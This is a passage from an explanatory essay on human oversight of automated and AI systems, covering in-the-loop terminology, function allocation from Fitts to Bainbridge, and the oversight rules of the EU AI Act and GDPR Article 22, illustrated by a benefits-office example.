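# Human oversight requirements and the divide between humans and machines

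## What does it mean to require a human in the loop?

Human oversight requirements are rules that oblige an organisation to have people approve, supervise or reconsider what an automated system produces. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto find that European Union law regulates how people and machines work together in fields as varied as public administration, online content moderation, drones and financial markets. The best-known provisions are Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on the supervision of high-risk AI systems, and Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on decisions that software makes alone. The reason for such rules is that automated systems make mistakes, some of them unfair or dangerous, and a person with the power to step in might stop a mistake before it hurts anyone.

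Human oversight is popularly called having a "human in the loop". The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces an output and moves on to the next case. Having a human in it can mean several different things, so an organisation that promises this commits itself to very little until it specifies which one it means.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who has to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it is someone who authorises a consequential action. In machine learning, it is a person whose labels or corrections help train the model.

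In the weapons debate, "human in the loop" has a strict meaning. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition of human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, an explainer from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses the term more loosely for AI systems whose operation includes human feedback or intervention. This definition would cover both a robot that cannot fire without an order and a chatbot with a thumbs-down button.

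European policy works with a set of three terms. The European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* list human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command as ways to achieve oversight. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a questionnaire with which organisations can check their own systems, spells them out:

- Human in the loop is the capability of a person to step in each time the system goes through a decision.
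- Human on the loop is the capability to intervene while designers are working on the system and to monitor it once it runs.
- Human in command is the capability to oversee the system's whole activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

The expert group's wording requires only the "capability" for human intervention, so a clerk who could step into every decision but never has to is in the loop. Under Human Rights Watch's wording she is not, because the machine can act without her.

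### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose asking what the human's action causes instead of where the human stands in relation to a loop. They point out that computer scientists use "human in the loop" for both an annotator to whom a learning system repeatedly sends difficult examples for labeling and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. There is no label unless the annotator acts, whereas the recommendation goes through if the manager does nothing.

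Baum and Laux base their definitions on that difference. A person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. They call this role a gate. A person is on the loop if and only if the process produces a decision whenever nobody outside it steps in, and there is some possible course of events in which the person steps in and prevents, changes or overrides the decision or the process itself. They call this role a switch. The word "effectively" in the first definition means that if a decision needs a person's signature before it counts, that person is a gate, however little thought they give to signing.

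The boundary is easy to miss on an engineering scale of levels of automation from 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. On the scale, this is one more small step towards automation. For Baum and Laux, the human has changed from a gate into a switch, and doing nothing now allows the action instead of preventing it.

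A switch can work at three different times. In synchronous correction, someone watches the system during operation and can act before an output takes effect. In asynchronous correction, a person reviews daily logs or a weekly audit afterwards and changes how the system will treat later cases, for example by adjusting a parameter or ordering retraining, but the outputs already issued stay as they are. In anticipatory correction, someone sets limits in advance on what the system may do, observes how it behaves within them, and revises them. Baum and Laux insist that the limits be open to revision and apply to a live system in a particular setting, because otherwise every ordinary design choice would count as human involvement.

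Whether someone is a gate or a switch also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. She can influence the braking only in advance, if the car lets her adjust how readily it brakes.

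None of this vocabulary is official. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight work, adopts Baum and Laux's distinction. A draft European standard on human oversight, summarised in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has its own terms.

### Oversight, intervention and review

Terms such as "human in the loop" describe a person's position. Legal texts more often use the words "oversight", "intervention" and "review", which apply to different things.

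*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using the system for a particular task. Overseers monitor the system by comparing its behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. When something looks wrong, they intervene by correcting an output, halting the process, escalating a case or having the system retrained. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), has a similar definition and concentrates on the period in which an operator can still act before an output takes effect.

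Both works judge the effectiveness of oversight by its results, above all by whether it prevents harm or makes it less severe. This standard demands more than putting a person on the loop. A supervisor who has a stop button but doesn't know when to press it is a switch in Baum and Laux's sense, but they would not call her an overseer. They reserve that term for someone outside the decision chain who has the preparation to monitor and intervene.

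Intervention also has a narrower legal meaning. In data protection law, human intervention is a safeguard for the individual, in which a person reconsiders a single automated decision about them, usually at their request. Schwemer and Koivisto describe it as a backup for when automation fails.

Review overlaps with intervention. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform may let software remove a post, but if the user complains, qualified staff have to take part in handling the complaint. But "review" can also mean that an auditor reads last week's logs when no one has complained. Someone told that an office provides "human review" therefore has reason to ask whether the review can change the decision about her or only later decisions about other people.

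### One claim in a benefits office

Suppose that a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day, and software scores each one and marks it for payment or refusal. A warehouse worker whose hours have fallen applies for support. Her employer has just paid her several months of overdue wages in one sum. The software treats this sum as her regular monthly income, which puts her over the limit, and wrongly marks her claim for refusal. What happens next depends on where in the process the office has placed people.

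| Arrangement | Who can act | What she can change | When | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | A caseworker | The claim in front of her | Before the decision issues | No decision issues |
| Supervision with a stop control | A supervisor | Any single claim, or the whole day's batch | Until the letters leave at five o'clock | The software's decision issues |
| Review on complaint | A second caseworker | The one refusal under complaint | After it has taken effect | The refusal stands |

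If a caseworker must approve every decision, she can open the payslip, see the back pay and grant the claim. If the whole staff is at home with flu, the day's 1,000 claims wait. Five caseworkers on a seven-hour day have about two minutes for each claim, and the office would need 36 caseworkers to spend 15 minutes on each. A caseworker who signs without looking is rubber-stamping, which means routinely approving a machine's output without really assessing it. Even then, the letter can't go out until she signs.

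When the human supervises with a stop control, a day out with the flu makes no difference to the output. The supervisor normally watches a screen showing the refusal rate and a list of unusual cases. The software classes the warehouse worker's claim as an ordinary case of too much income, so the claim never reaches the list and the refusal goes out. If the supervisor had happened to open the file and reverse the result, she would have been as necessary to that decision as the caseworker at the gate, but unnecessary to the other 999. She could also halt the batch, but that would delay everyone whose payment was correct.

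Whether this supervisor is in the loop could depend on one software setting. Baum and Laux class "decisions released only after batch review" as synchronous correction with a delay. That classification fits if the letters go out at five whether or not anyone has looked at them. If the letters are held until the supervisor signs them, she is in the loop by Baum and Laux's own definition.

When review happens only on complaint, the claimant has to read the letter, suspect an error and write in. The second caseworker can then replace the refusal and perhaps backdate the payment, but the warehouse worker has gone some weeks without the money. Another claimant with the same back pay who does not complain gets nothing. This arrangement does not fit neatly into the three timings. The second caseworker acts after the decision, but asynchronous correction, as Baum and Laux define it, changes only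 future decisions, and she changes one already issued. One way to fit her in is to treat the complaint as the start of a second decision process, in which she is a gate because no answer goes out without her.

The office can add the slower kinds of correction to any of these arrangements. An analyst who samples refusals every month may spot the back-pay error and have the income rule rewritten. That helps next month's claimants, but the warehouse worker's refusal stands unless somebody reopens it. Or the manager can set a rule in advance that sends every claim with conflicting income records to a caseworker. The EDPS recommends something similar for welfare systems and gives conflicting income records as one example. Under this rule, a caseworker would have seen the warehouse worker's claim before any letter went out, because her declared income doesn't match her employer's record. Here the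 manager acts as a switch ahead of time, and the caseworker acts as a gate for those claims only.

### The dispute

So far, every version of the office has been described as software plus a person, each making a separate contribution, and people disagree about whether that description is good enough for regulating or designing such an office. Schwemer and Koivisto argue in the Verfassungsblog essay that putting humans in the loop reproduces a human-machine dichotomy, which treats humans and machines as two separate kinds of actor with distinct abilities, tasks and legal standing. The EDPS warns that a system's suggestions shape the judgement of the person who has to check them, and rejects the assumption that a human and a machine will necessarily work better together. On this view, we would need to know about the caseworker's two minutes, her screen and her manager's targets before calling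 her a safeguard. The argument for the simpler description is that a refused claimant needs somebody to appeal to, and that an inspector can check whether a particular person had the power to stop a particular letter.

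## How did engineers come to divide work between people and machines?

The human-machine dichotomy that Schwemer and Koivisto criticise in European law predates those laws. Engineers needed it because anyone who designs a system with people in it has to decide which jobs to build machines for. They call this step function allocation, the assignment of each task to a human or a machine. The usual starting point is a list of human and machine abilities that Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, published in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951). He and nine colleagues were advising the board that planned the future of American air traffic control.

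The runway limited air traffic because it is the smallest space that every aircraft has to occupy, and planes from widely separated places needed it at about the same time. Controllers held the arrivals in stacks and moved them one at a time from one altitude layer to the next, which occasionally delayed flights by several hours. Radar and computers might improve on this, but nobody knew how much of the work to hand over to them. Fitts points out that deciding to build a machine for some operation usually implies an earlier decision that the machine will do it better, faster or more reliably than a person. There were few rules for making that earlier decision.

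The group imagined four systems. In the first, everything would be automatic, and people would only build and repair the equipment. In the second, the equipment would be automatic, but people would watch it and be ready to take over. In the third, machines would do most of the work while people performed certain critical functions. In the fourth, people would go on making the decisions, with much better displays and computers to help them. To choose among these, the group asked what people can do better than machines and what machines can do better than people.

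### Eleven statements

The answer was a list of six human advantages and five machine advantages.

| Humans surpass present-day machines at | Present-day machines surpass humans at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
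| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively, from many observations to a new principle | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts had measurements to support some of these entries. In one experiment, blindfolded pilots sat in an aircraft until they were disoriented, then looked at their instruments and had to level out. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin, and an automatic pilot would have reacted much sooner. For other entries, he admitted he had little better than informed opinion. For example, he thought people might cope with overload better than machines, because automatic telephone exchanges had broken down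 completely in disasters where human operators would probably have got a few calls through.

He also qualified the list as a whole. It covered only the machines of its day, since nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. A designer also had to consider cost, training and whether people would keep up skills they seldom used.

Fitts thought people were poor at monitoring, which weakens any case for human oversight that cites him. In his view, they grow bored and inattentive when little happens, and they cannot take over sensibly in an emergency unless they already know where the traffic is. He advised having machines monitor people, with equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked roughly like this, with people speeding the trains along and mainly automatic machinery guarding against collisions. The report's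 foreword predicted that readers would dispute this advice, and oversight rules usually have people monitor machines instead.

### Ten levels and four stages

A two-column list suggests that each function goes either to a person or to a machine. In many systems they share it, for instance when a computer proposes an action and a person accepts it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, dealt with such sharing in remotely controlled underwater vehicles, where an operator at the surface supervises a partly automatic machine below. They arranged the possibilities on a scale of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the scale the form in which engineers now usually quote it:

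1. The human does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer allows the human a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
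9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the human.
10. The computer decides and acts on everything, ignoring the human.

The change from gate to switch that Baum and Laux describe falls between levels five and six. Levels seven to nine differ only in what the human is told afterwards.

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A medical scanner may be highly automatic in producing and analysing an image while the doctor alone decides on treatment, so a single number would not describe how automated the whole process is.

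### Allocating a landing

An instrument approach shows how the method works. A pilot in cloud follows a radio beam down towards the runway. At a fixed minimum height, the pilot must climb away and try again unless they can see enough of the runway to land. The table divides this task into steps and uses Fitts's comparison to assign each one to a person or a machine.

| Step | Stage | Better performer | Reason |
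|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the aircraft's distance from the beam | Acquiring information | Machine | No human sense can pick up a radio signal |
| Combine that distance with the heading to find the drift | Analysis | Machine | Computation |
| Choose a correction in bank and pitch | Decision | Machine | The correction follows from the drift by a rule |
| Move the controls | Action | Machine | Quick, smooth response |
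| Judge at minimum height whether to land | Decision | Human | Pattern perception and judgement |
| Deal with a truck on the runway | All four | Human | Improvisation |

In 1951 the pilot did much of the machine's share of the work by hand. Fitts describes him as a very busy man and mentions two ways to relieve him. A radar operator on the ground could track the plane and tell him what heading and rate of descent to fly, or an onboard computer could show him from moment to moment how to change his bank and pitch. With the computer, choosing the correction is at level four because the machine suggests one action, but moving the controls stays at level one. If engineers connect an autopilot to the same signals, both steps rise to about level seven, because the autopilot flies the correction and the instruments show the pilot what it has done.

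The pilot still decides whether to land, but by then he has not touched the controls for several minutes. If the autopilot fails, he will have to fly the aircraft as part of dealing with the unexpected.

### What the comparison leaves out

Some of the strongest criticism of this method came from within the field. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) quotes a 1963 paper in which Nehemiah Jordan calls all the facts in the Fitts list correct. He objected to measuring people and machines on one scale. To compare a pilot with an autopilot at holding a heading, we have to describe the job in terms that fit both, as an error to detect and a correction to apply. Once the description is complete, an engineer can build a machine to match it, and the machine will generally do the job better. People are then left with whatever nobody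 has yet managed to describe. Jordan saw people as flexible but inconsistent and machines as consistent but inflexible, which is a reason to combine them rather than compare them task by task.

By 1962 Fitts had reached a similar view. He wrote that our inability to build a machine for some human function merely shows that psychologists do not yet understand the function, and he called his own list-making "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou reply that the list includes human abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that nobody can describe mechanically. That was a good reply in 1951, but it is weaker in their paper, where they also report that machine learning has brought inductive reasoning into computers.

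In "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) examines the job left to people after tasks are divided between them and machines. She writes mainly about industrial process plants, such as chemical works, where an operator is expected to take over in abnormal conditions. Designers may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate the operator. But designers also make mistakes, and the operator has to deal with the results. Designers leave the operator every task that proved too hard to automate, and these tasks may not make a sensible job because nobody planned them as one.

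Two of the tasks left to people are watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. It also requires knowing what state the plant is in, which operators normally learn by controlling it. Because the automation tends to fail in unusual conditions, the person who takes over needs to be more skilled than an ordinary operator, despite having had less practice.

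Monitoring is no easier, because people cannot keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens, as experiments have confirmed. An alarm can alert the operator when something goes wrong, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Even an attentive operator cannot check each decision as it happens if the computer weighs more information than he can, and does so faster. He can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, although the designer gave the computer the job because human judgement was supposed to be worse. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

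Fitts had noticed several of these problems, and de Winter and Dodou complain with some justice that he gets too little credit. He warned that a pilot who relies on automatic landing equipment may forget how to land by hand, but he treated this as one more consideration for the designer to weigh. Bainbridge traces the problem to the procedure itself. If engineers automate each task that a machine does better, people are left with the remaining tasks, and their role gets worse as engineers get better at automating. Engineers can reduce the problem by having pilots fly some approaches by hand, but then they are no longer allocating that task to the better performer. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, finds a similar pattern in law. In five case studies, lawmakers tried to protect some value by adding a person to the loop or removing one, and left the value less secure.

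Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further in 2002 and rejected what critics call the substitution assumption, the belief that a machine can replace a human in one task, or a human can be added to check a machine, without changing the rest of the work. According to de Winter and Dodou, Dekker and Woods argued that automating a task creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, and that people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses for a designer to trade against each other.

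Fitts's own report describes what happened when traffic control centres installed new boards for displaying the progress of flights. In most centres the assistant could no longer see what the controller was doing, so he could not help with much of the work and learned little about the controller's job. The aviation authority thought it might have to open special schools to replace this training. A function-by-function comparison would have given the old boards one task, showing flight information. Assistants had also been learning the controller's job by working with them, but this became obvious only after the boards were removed.

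Parasuraman and colleagues agree that automation changes human activity and can create new demands for coordination. They disagree with Dekker and Woods about whether to keep allocating functions. Dekker and Woods advised designers to stop asking who does what and ask how to make automated systems good team players. This line of thought leads to joint cognitive systems, in which the person and the machine are designed and judged together. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, argues that EU policy papers on AI recommended human oversight without taking account of the earlier research on its limits.

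In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, recommended giving up levels of autonomy. It objected that the levels direct attention to the computer, when a mission's success depends on how the computer and its operators work together. A drone may also hold its altitude by itself while its crew chooses every target, and the crew may delegate more or less during the flight. A commander therefore learns very little from a single level for the whole drone. The four stages address part of this objection, but they do not account for changes during the mission.

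Shneiderman (2020) objects to the assumption that more automation means less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and recommends designs that are high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure faster than any photographer could, but the photographer still chooses what to photograph and when. On the ten-level scale, this counts as a loss of human control, although the photographer has probably gained some.

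### Why the list survives

Some sixty years after the Fitts list appeared, de Winter and Dodou cited a 1997 review in which the list, or some variant of it, was the function allocation technique that practitioners used most. They think it deserves its success. They treat it as a scientific theory of how engineers have actually allocated functions, and judge it by six criteria: plausible assumptions, consistency with what is known, interpretability, simplicity, fit with the data, and application to new cases. They think it does well because it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that a function gets automated if a machine outperforms a person at it, and otherwise automating it makes little sense.

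They also object, fairly, that the alternatives, theories of teamwork and complementarity, list many things for a designer to consider but don't settle practical questions such as whether to automate braking. These theories are also hard to test, because almost any outcome is compatible with the claim that people and machines should cooperate.

Still, the defence succeeds by changing what the list is for. A theory can correctly predict that airlines will automate the approach without showing whether the pilot will be able to take over, which was Bainbridge's question. The general rule, "Give the job to whichever does it better", is also much harder to refute than the eleven statements, because it fits any state of technology by leaving open who does what better. The statements could turn out to be wrong, and de Winter and Dodou concede that some of them may have.

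By 2011, researchers could already point to computers that beat people at chess and, under certain conditions, at recognising faces and reading lips, but they took some comfort from the fact that people still did the improvising. Fitts had illustrated that ability by inviting his readers to think of all the ways he could have written the paragraph they were reading. A language model can now write many versions of that paragraph. Developers also make most AI systems through a form of inductive reasoning, by extracting general patterns from large amounts of data.

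The advantage of human-machine teams can also disappear as machines improve. Jones recounts an online chess tournament in 2005 in which two amateurs, working skilfully with their computers, beat both a supercomputer and teams of grandmasters. This was a good argument for human-machine teams at the time, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Similarly, the next version of a benefits system's software could remove the reason for having a caseworker check its decisions if she is there because her judgement is better than the software's, but not if she is there because claimants need somebody to appeal to.

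### The person as part of a program

Computer scientists arrived at a similar division. In his 1960 essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider observed that computers could handle only problems that somebody had formulated in advance. If an alternative came up that the programmer had not foreseen, the process stopped and waited. He wanted people and computers to work on a problem together while it was still taking shape. He guessed that this partnership would take five years to develop and that people would use it for 15 years before machines could do much of the thinking alone, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

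Active learning, a technique in machine learning, gives the person a much smaller part. A program starts with a few labelled examples, say ten photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and thousands of unlabelled ones. It trains on the ten, then selects the unlabelled photograph for which its prediction is least certain. A person labels that photograph, and the program retrains and selects another. This saves a great deal of labour because nobody has to label the easy pictures. The person is a gate, like the annotator in Baum and Laux's example, but she has no say in which pictures she labels or what the finished program is for.

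*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact description of the person as a component. It uses the oracle machine from the theory of computation, which is an ordinary step-by-step program, T, that can consult an outside source called the oracle. At certain points T writes down a question w, the oracle instantly replaces w with an answer f(w), and the program continues. In the paper, T stands for the automated process and f for the person. Their combined computation, written T^f, depends on how T uses the answers.

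They count a question as a "real query" only if different answers leave different sets of outputs possible. Halting the machine does not count as an output. This gives three main arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner in a car:

- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries. The planner shows one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it. If a route comes out at all, it is the same one whoever is driving.
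- In endpoint action there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer to it is the output. The planner shows several routes and the driver picks one. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In involved interaction there is more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. Driver and planner settle the departure time, the stops and the type of road in turn. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

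Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, because each query reveals something about what the program is doing and gives the person a chance to redirect it. But it also makes responsibility harder to trace, since after a long exchange it may be impossible to tell whose contribution led to a bad result. They also show why the mathematics is not enough for a designer. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2^20 (1,048,576) routes, but only the questions are practical for a driver.

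This classification groups cases differently from Baum and Laux's. A driver who must accept the single route before the car will move is a gate in their terms, but only a trivial monitor here, because she can only prevent an output. This seems reasonable for a route planner but less so for a benefits office, where a halted claim leaves the claimant without money, which they would certainly regard as an outcome.

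A larger difficulty is that the analysis treats the person as an oracle. It holds f fixed while T varies, as if she would answer the same way whatever program she worked with. Dekker and Woods deny this. Chiodo and colleagues recognize that people do not behave like abstract oracles, and they also list failures in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and the surroundings. One of their cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with nothing for the operator to do, and it gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, too late to respond as an oracle, which answers instantly, would have.

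Levels of autonomy have come back into use with AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something risky, and an observer can do little more than watch and switch it off. Naming the levels after the user improves on the older scale because designers have to specify what the person will do. The Defense Science Board's complaint still applies. Someone who has an agent book her travel may be an observer while it searches for flights and an approver when it pays. Calling her an approver also doesn't settle whether she agreed to let the agent buy a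 ticket without her approval if her flight is cancelled at three in the morning and the last seat on the next one is about to go.

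## What do current laws require the human to do?

A lawmaker who requires human oversight must specify which systems the rule covers, what the person must be able to do and who must arrange the oversight. Each of these choices leaves some systems out.

Most of the rules work in one of two ways. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to provide an overseer for risky systems, which remain just as regulated once they have one. The data protection laws of the EU, Britain and California restrict decisions that software makes alone, so an organisation can often avoid the restrictions by adding a person. Courts and regulators have therefore had to work out how much that person must do.

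### What the AI Act demands of the system

The AI Act's oversight rules cover high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. The others are intended for uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, border control and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The last of these uses covers the benefits office with its 1,000 claims a day.

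The Act splits the work between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and then supplies it, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Here, a software company would be the provider and the benefits office would be the deployer.

Article 14 is mostly addressed to the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, still has the 2024 wording. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The paragraph mentions in particular the risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

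Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them in where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. *Recital 73*, an explanatory note to the Act available from Mishcon de Reya, recommends built-in limits that the system cannot override, where appropriate. For the benefits office, such a limit could block any refusal when the income records conflict. The provider could instead use the manual to tell the office to have someone check those cases. Paragraph 3 allows either method if it suits the risk, but the second works only if the office follows the manual.

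Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
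- intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Paragraph 4 lists abilities but does not oblige anyone to use them on a particular case. The benefits office could let its software issue all 1,000 decisions unread while a supervisor with the stop control had every ability on the list. In Baum and Laux's terms, the Act requires a switch, though a well-informed one. The clause on automation bias also requires little, since a caseworker may know that she tends to agree with the computer and still go on agreeing with it.

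Schwemer and Koivisto complain in their Verfassungsblog essay that Article 14 presumes people with "almost superhuman capacities". That fairly describes the article's full list, but a provider could cite the words "as appropriate and proportionate" to argue that its customers need less than the full list.

Paragraph 5 is different because it requires people to act. It applies to remote biometric identification, for example when software matches a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a camera flags a passer-by as a wanted man, two officers must each confirm the match before anyone stops him, so either officer can prevent the stop.

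Paragraph 5 has a wide exception that lets EU and national legislatures waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Authorities in these areas have the most obvious uses for such a system, so the exception can remove the Act's strictest human check where it would probably matter most. A separate rule still prohibits police from relying solely on the system's output when they make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone identified from recorded footage.

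### What the deployer must arrange

The provider can design a good stop button, but the deployer chooses who oversees the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that following the instructions may create a serious risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

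Article 26 sets no maximum number of cases for an overseer and no minimum time for each, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. The benefits office would have to argue that two minutes per claim counts as "necessary support". A regulator could reject that argument, but the Act contains no number to compare the two minutes with.

An employer that deploys a high-risk system at the workplace must first tell workers and their representatives. A deployer whose Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people must inform those people. The warehouse worker would therefore learn that software played a part in the decision to refuse her, whether or not a caseworker signed it.

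None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses (originally August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027). The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

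According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cooley gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. If the benefits office installs its software in early 2027 and does not change the design, Article 14 may not apply to the software until that deadline.

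### Getting out of the high-risk class

The benefits office is still covered by the Act if it adds a caseworker. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which stays the same however many people are involved. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use that oversight as proof that a system is low-risk.

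The provider can get out by giving the machine less to do. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk and meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
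- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Small differences in what a system does determine whether it can be exempted. In one of the Commission's examples, software scans visa applications, files each document in a fixed folder such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. The provider may be able to exempt this software, but not if it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because that involves evaluating them. Similarly, software that shows a benefits caseworker the relevant legal provisions may count as preparatory, but software that recommends an outcome for the claim does not.

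A provider cannot avoid this by splitting the recommendation into parts that look harmless. When one module extracts the claimant's income, another compares it with the limit and a third sorts the files by urgency, the Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences the decision. It applies the same principle to AI agents that coordinate with one another.

The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation or reliability. Software that scores benefit claims probably does this. For other systems, the provider makes its own assessment, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing that registration, but Cooley reports that Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form. The guidelines were a draft, and the European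 Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page invited comments until 23 July 2026.

According to its recitals, the Act also does not cover a much older kind of software, programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Such a program could easily make the back-pay error. If a programmer once wrote "treat the latest payment as monthly income", the warehouse worker would get the same wrong refusal, but from software that the Act does not define as an AI system.

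### What "solely" means in the GDPR

The GDPR does cover that programmer's rule, because Article 22 applies to automated processing of personal data whether or not it involves AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a benefit or loan. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so an organisation can violate Article 22 even if nobody objects.

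As an exception, an organisation may let software decide alone when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

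Outside those exceptions, whether Article 22 applies depends on the word "solely". Read literally, the word would let a bank avoid the article by paying someone to click "confirm". In guidelines they revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and not a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the person routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence over it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

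The guidelines thus require more than Baum and Laux's definition of a gate, which even a rubber-stamping caseworker meets. Under the guidelines, her office is still making solely automated decisions. A caseworker who has full authority and intends to read the file, but has only two minutes, is harder to classify. She can change the result, but she will seldom have time to consider all the relevant data, and the guidelines do not specify how much reading is enough.

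In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court considered a challenge by drivers to Uber's decisions to close their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their part in the decisions had been much more than symbolic, and it treated the decisions as automated. An employer who relies on human review may therefore have to show what the reviewers did, not only that they existed.

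### The SCHUFA judgment

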